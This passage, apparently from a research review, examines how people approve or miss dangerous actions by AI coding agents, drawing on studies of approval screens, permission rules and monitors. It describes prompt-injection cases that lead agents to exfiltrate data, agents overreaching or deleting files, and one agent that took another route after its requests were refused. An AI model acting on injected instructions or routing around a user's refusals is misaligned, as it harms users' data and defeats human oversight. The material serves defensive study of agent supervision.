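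The recommendation is compatible with the test if careful reviewers catch far more than the testers did. They may well, since someone who knows the system and would have to repair it has more information and more motivation. But Anthropic has not published a catch rate for such reviewers, and the testers' 17% catch rate early in a session suggests that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough. Given the damage a wrong deletion in production can do, the advice is sensible as an addition to the classifier, but relying on the review alone would assume a level of care that nobody has measured.

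### Outside reactions and the nearest independent comparison

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported the company's figures without independent verification. Anthropic paid two outside organisations, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, to attack auto mode, but they tested the software, not the human reviewers it replaces. In Apollo's tests, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

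Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals data, but each command would look like routine preparation. Willison prefers to run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage, and Grigorev reached the same conclusion.

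The closest independent comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had a rather different result. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and payments. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review by a model, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something or spending money.

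The people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Yan's other figures imply approximate blocking rates for all three groups. The people with rules set 140 rules, four each, so there were 35 of them, and they faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Of these, 148 went ahead, so the group blocked about 40%. The automated review therefore blocked about 54%, and the people who approved each action blocked about 60%.

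People who approved each action did at least as well as the model, whereas in Anthropic's test people did far worse than the model. A difference of six points could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, and Yan's reviewing model was not Anthropic's classifier. The contrast between 60% and 13.6% is more interesting. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and seven of them deserved rejection, compared with one in an entire session in Anthropic's test. Experiments on rare targets and habituation suggest that both conditions should help. Yan also described the actions in plain language, and the participants had practised judging examples beforehand. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences matters most.

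The results for the group with rules suggest that fewer prompts don't always help. Its members saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and a larger share of the actions covered by their rules was overreach, yet they let more of it through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so could not isolate the cause.

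### How developers supervise agents at work

Developers' own descriptions help explain why so many prompts get little attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

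If these answers were accurate, we would expect a catch rate well above 13.6%. The groups differ, so we can't conclude from the comparison that the respondents exaggerated, but people often overestimate how careful they are. Recruitment through professional contacts and social media may also have attracted practitioners who were especially interested in permissions.

The interviewees gave several reasons for repeatedly approving requests. One "stopped caring" because the agent kept asking for similar things. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time, and a third often approved requests in a rush to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from fatigue or time pressure, and that tools should not treat it as a lasting preference.

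Of the practitioners surveyed, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, 69.2% said they are less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee asks why a deletion is needed and, if there is a good reason, prefers to do it himself. These answers give some reason to expect people to catch obvious deletions more often than other dangers. But people can only catch a deletion if the prompt makes it recognisable and they are still reading the prompts.

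Even rejecting a request may not prevent the action. The same interviewee once refused several requests while an agent was debugging, and it eventually stopped asking and took another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected the limits he had tried to set. Each of his refusals counts as a success in a catch rate, even if the agent went on to do the same thing another way.

Developers seldom watch the agent while it works. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and when they did look, they skimmed. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, and some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it midway. They put more effort into preparing a plan beforehand and checking the result afterwards. This works poorly for destructive operations, because the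 data may be gone by the time they check.

How strictly the developers interviewed checked the result depended on the work. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They generally gave agents small tasks, so there was less to watch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may have more reason to monitor them but find it harder to do so. In the more recent survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents during a task, but 40.2% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

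### Whether people notice their own lapses

An approver who notices her attention has lapsed can take a break or ask a colleague to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools to find out whether people do notice. Some had knowingly stopped checking work they considered unimportant. Others had realised only later, when something went wrong. One started paying attention again after finding that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

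The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the error. The last two had no defect. Participants knew from the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

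Participants found and corrected 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the failures.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others.

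Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but their tests produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and in five of those they looked at the evidence without seeing what it meant. An organisation that logs whether an approver opened the preview or ran a test would have recorded nearly all of these people as diligent.

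A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates between 8% and 75%. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after an obvious error than on those before it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat the rapid decline as suggestive. If the decline is real, an approver who has just caught a bad command will be most alert for the next request and may relax after a single harmless one.

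## What the approver is shown: an experiment with four approval screens

Even an attentive approver can judge a request only from what is on the screen. In Anthropic's test, testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, although the danger was visible in the command itself. Other requests look harmless however carefully the approver reads them, because the reason to reject them is something the agent did several steps earlier.

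*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It follows them and copies the individual invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

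The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the contents of the file make the action forbidden. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action permitted on its own completes a workflow the user has forbidden. In a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, the problem is visible in the request.

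Deletions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent moves last year's contracts into a temporary folder to make room elsewhere and, nine steps later, asks to empty that folder. An approver who sees only the last request has no reason to object.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice requests, each volunteer approved or rejected 12 requests, six of them harmful, from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing.

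One screen showed only a short description of the action, like an ordinary prompt. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action. In the invoice example, it showed the user's restriction word for word and placed the history of report.csv beside the pending transfer. A statement above the buttons explained that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. Participants could open the log entries behind this statement. The screen did not label the transfer a violation, so participants had to compare it with the restriction themselves.

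| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Instruction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

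The last column, calculated from the approval rates, matters because people with the fuller screens also rejected more harmless requests, so some of the improvement could have come from general caution. The group with the short description caught 45% of the harmful requests, and the last group caught 76%. If the short-description group had rejected 14.2% of harmless requests, as the last group did, its sensitivity implies that it would have caught about 57% of the harmful ones. Greater readiness to reject therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 31 percentage points between the groups, and a better ability to tell the requests apart accounts for the other 19.

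Most of the benefit came from adding facts. The share of harmful requests that people approved was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which arranged the same facts by consequence. Comprehension followed the same pattern. People answered 57.1% of questions correctly with the short description, 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the ledger.

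The fuller screens also took more effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated the short description at 27.3 out of 100, the ledger at 43.0 and the log at 44.3. If an approver reviewed the earlier 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, at these rates and median times, she would approve 11 harmful requests with the short description. With the ledger, she would approve about five, but she would also wrongly reject about 580 more harmless requests and spend about 47 more hours deciding.

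Stopping six harmful requests would justify that only if each could do a great deal of damage. The tradeoff is more reasonable if a filter has already approved 9,000 harmless requests, because the ledger would then take her less than five extra hours and add about 57 false rejections.

### How certain the improvement is

The advantage of the ledger over the log could be due to chance. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They would have needed about 450 independent decisions on harmful requests per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference they observed. They had 120, and these were not independent because each person made six of them.

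The median decision was 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) only just excludes zero.

If the ledger works by connecting the pending action to earlier steps, it should help most with cumulative violations. But the improvement was about as large for local ones:

| Type of harmful request | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
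|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Dependent on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The last row overlaps with the others, and all these groups are small. Still, the ledger showed no benefit for the requests that most resemble a dangerous combination of steps in a long plan. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too condensed to explain a chain that runs through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

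The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it, that is, commit to it before seeing the data. They also do not say that they assigned people to the screens at random. The participants were unpaid and had nothing to lose from a wrong approval, so a person responsible for the data might take more care.

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. Harmful requests are much rarer at a real approval gate, so all four catch rates would probably be lower there. The screens may well rank in the same order, but nobody has tested whether approvers keep reading a full history after hundreds of harmless requests.

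### Where the statement of consequences comes from

The ledger's statements were correct in the experiment, but in a working system software has to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual operations and does not rely on the agent's own account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor records the file's inputs and their ancestry. If the agent renames report.csv or copies it into another file, the invoice rows are still recorded as ancestors of the resulting file. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares this history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

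The monitor does not treat data from every ancestor as still present in the file. A file that contains only totals is also built from raw invoice rows, so the sentence above the buttons would be true of the permitted file too. The approver has to check the history to see whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

In a test on 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. It flagged 86% of cumulative violations when records were complete and 64% when part of the record was missing.

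Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions without asking anyone. Under attack, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs without the block and in six with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to seven. With the block, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The researchers suggest letting the block handle clear violations and sending "unknown" cases to a person, with the missing evidence stated, which would leave approvers with fewer but harder requests.

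Hossain and colleagues did not test what people do when the statement above the buttons is wrong, though they warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause automation bias. An approver who has learned to rely on the statement may stop checking the history.

### A display that made people more confident in wrong answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on this problem. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, the agent system that asks for consent before risky actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

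In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

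The second study compared shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price.

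For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements. It marked each requirement with a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The display also listed the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

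| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The new display's apparent small improvement in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display. The new display made people more confident about the errors they missed, though the size of that effect is very uncertain because the figures cover only 11 missed errors per display. The time saving could also be due to chance.

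The check marks probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, participants saw a green check mark beside it. Many participants also checked the parts where a mistake would be easy to see, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked an error elsewhere.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their results slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The two findings are compatible because the ledger's statements came from recorded events and were true. Also, people in one study decided on pending actions, while people in the other judged finished answers. The source of a summary may well matter more than its layout. If an agent puts a green check next to "backup exists" on its own deletion plan, the approver has only the agent's opinion.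 A line with the date and size of the last successful backup, taken directly from the backup system, would let the approver check that claim.

### Short commands that hide their effects

Even a screen that shows the exact command can leave out its effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. In the reports of harm or attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%). Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved at least some permanent loss.

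The researchers attribute 31 reports partly to uninformative approval prompts. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever setup.py contains.

The command `cargo build` is similar. It compiles a program written in Rust, but it can also run scripts that came with other people's packages. Zhong and colleagues describe how a malicious package could use such a script to read the user's private login key and change her settings. An approver would see only the command, which is the same for a harmless build.

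Punctuation can also make a command's effect hard to see. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems, an unquoted "~" stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. Only someone who knew this rule and noticed the missing quotation marks could have spotted the problem by reading the command.

Like other incident reports, these don't give a catch rate. In 80 of the reports, users had also let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues used an AI agent to label most of the reports and then reviewed its labels by hand, so the exact counts depend partly on that process.

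Their remedy is YoloFS, a file system that lets the command run but holds back every change, then lists the files that the agent has modified, deleted or renamed. The user decides at the end whether to keep the changes. The list is more reliable than a prediction because it records what the command actually did. Reading a secret file cannot be reversed, so YoloFS can ask for permission first.

In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents that could see these effects noticed and undid the damage. The other changes remained on hold for a person to review. The tests did not measure whether people would find a harmful deletion in a list of such changes, and an hour's work could produce a long list. YoloFS also protects only files it controls, so it could not hold back an instruction to a cloud provider to delete a database.

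### Permissions with a limited scope

Another approach is to ask the approver less often, but about something more specific than a whole tool. Many agent systems offer only "allow once" and "always allow". A user who chooses "always allow" when an agent emails a brochure also permits it to email any other file to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a tool that offers narrower choices, such as always allowing attachments from one folder to one recipient. It then prompts the user again only for actions outside that scope.

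In a trial, 16 people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary permission prompts. They chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and an unrestricted one in 13.3% of decisions with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions run under permissions that people had already given. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

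Before the trial, only three of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. For people like these, a narrow permission is safer than a broad one. But the results are about the permissions people granted, so they don't give a catch rate. A researcher moderated each session over video, which may have encouraged favourable opinions.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. In one session, an agent that had permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another. The researchers decided which actions went beyond a permission, and such actions are not necessarily harmful. When ConLeash detects one, it usually just prompts the user again, so the outcome still depends on the user's answer.

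### Rules that people write for themselves

In Yan's experiment, people who had set their own rules in advance blocked less of the agent's overreach than people who approved every action. One of the seven overreaching actions was permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

| How permissions worked | People asked about the deletion | Approved it |
|---|---|---|
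| Approval of every action | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions sent to the user | 44 | 16 (36%) |
| Rules written by the user | 29 | 17 (59%) |

The 59% excludes six of the last group's 35 members, who saw no prompt because they had chosen "allow" or "never" for deletions. Leaving them out could distort the figure, since the most cautious people may have chosen "never". Even if all six had chosen "never", 17 of the 35 (49%) would still have let the agent delete the timesheet.

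Some of the other overreaching actions were hardly dangerous. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. That call does not explain the pattern, because without it, people approved 32% of the remaining overreaching actions when they decided on every action, 40% with automated review and 61% under their own rules.

Choosing "ask", which may feel cautious, only postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer. The participants' "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to notice them. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. The participants could not have known in advance that all of these actions would be overreach, and a blanket "never" would also have blocked required deletions.

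Yan added some participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap between this group and the people who approved every action was slightly larger, so the result does not depend on them. People felt about equally in control in all three groups, so their sense of control did not show how well the arrangement protected them.

With more specific prohibitions, an organisation may not have to choose between "ask" and a blanket "never". Li and colleagues let participants write rules such as never accessing files outside a project folder. Their software correctly enforced 45 of 48 rules, and the three failures came from vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos". An organisation could likewise prohibit an agent from deleting anything on a list of live databases while allowing it to clean up test servers.

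### Binding an approval to the exact action

A good decision about a plan doesn't help if a different plan then runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this problem with online payments. European rules require a payment code to be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees, so the code becomes invalid if either changes.

Software can do the same for an agent's action. It writes the action in a standard form, including every argument, and computes a digest, a short code that in practice changes whenever any part of the action changes. The approval applies only to that digest. Just before the action runs, the software checks that the action still matches the digest. If the agent has changed the recipient, the folder or anything else, the software must ask for approval again. The approval should also expire and work only once, so that the agent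 cannot reuse it. Saved Terraform plans apply the same principle to infrastructure.

Many agent systems lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents. They could test the connection between approval and action in eight of them, and four of those eight allowed the action to change after approval.

Binding works only as well as the description of the action. If the approval covers the text `python3 setup.py`, someone can change the file setup.py and the text will still match. An approval to delete a folder by name will still match after someone adds files to the folder. To prevent this, the digest would have to include the script's contents or the folder's list of files. Any change to them would then require another approval, which could become tiresome for a folder in constant use.

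None of this helps the approver judge the action in front of her. Suppose she reviews 20 harmful requests and catches half of them, and another five requests that were harmless when she approved them are then changed into harmful ones. Without binding, 15 harmful operations run. Binding sends the five changed requests back to her, and at the same catch rate she approves two or three of them. That leaves 12 or 13 harmful operations, including the ten she missed in the first place.

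Kodathala and colleagues similarly note that a person can approve a harmful action even when the screen describes it truthfully. They tested 15 language models as approvers, but no people. The models' catch rate rose from 30% to 98% when trusted software generated the description directly from the action instead of leaving the wording to the agent. The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The improvement came from the description, which binding alone does not change. It is unknown whether people would benefit as much.

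### Typing the name of what will be deleted

Some tools make the user type the name of a database or project before deleting it. How much this raises the catch rate is not established. Hossain and colleagues did not include this step in the four screens they compared, and the trials by Grunde-McLaughlin, Li and Yan did not include it either.

Typing a name should at least help against slips. If an administrator means to delete "finance-test" but clicks the row for "finance-archive", she will probably notice when she has to type the wrong name. Typing also takes longer than a click, which gives her a moment to reconsider.

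Typing the name should help less if the approver is mistaken about what it refers to. If she believes that the live "finance-archive" is a retired copy, she will type the name correctly and delete it. Grigorev would have had the same problem, because his duplicate and live databases could share a label. If the name is printed above the box, people can also copy it without thinking.

A more demanding version would ask the approver, before she sees the preview, how many objects she expects the operation to delete. The software would stop if her number differed from the one in the preview. Grigorev noticed his first mistake through such a mismatch, and a similar question about the total payment could have exposed the error at Citibank.

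Researchers could compare these designs by showing each participant one wrong deletion, caused by either a slip or a mistaken belief about the target, and counting how many people stop it. They would also need to include harmless deletions to measure how often people wrongly reject them. If 50% of people catch the wrong deletion with an ordinary button, an experiment would need nearly 400 people per design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%.
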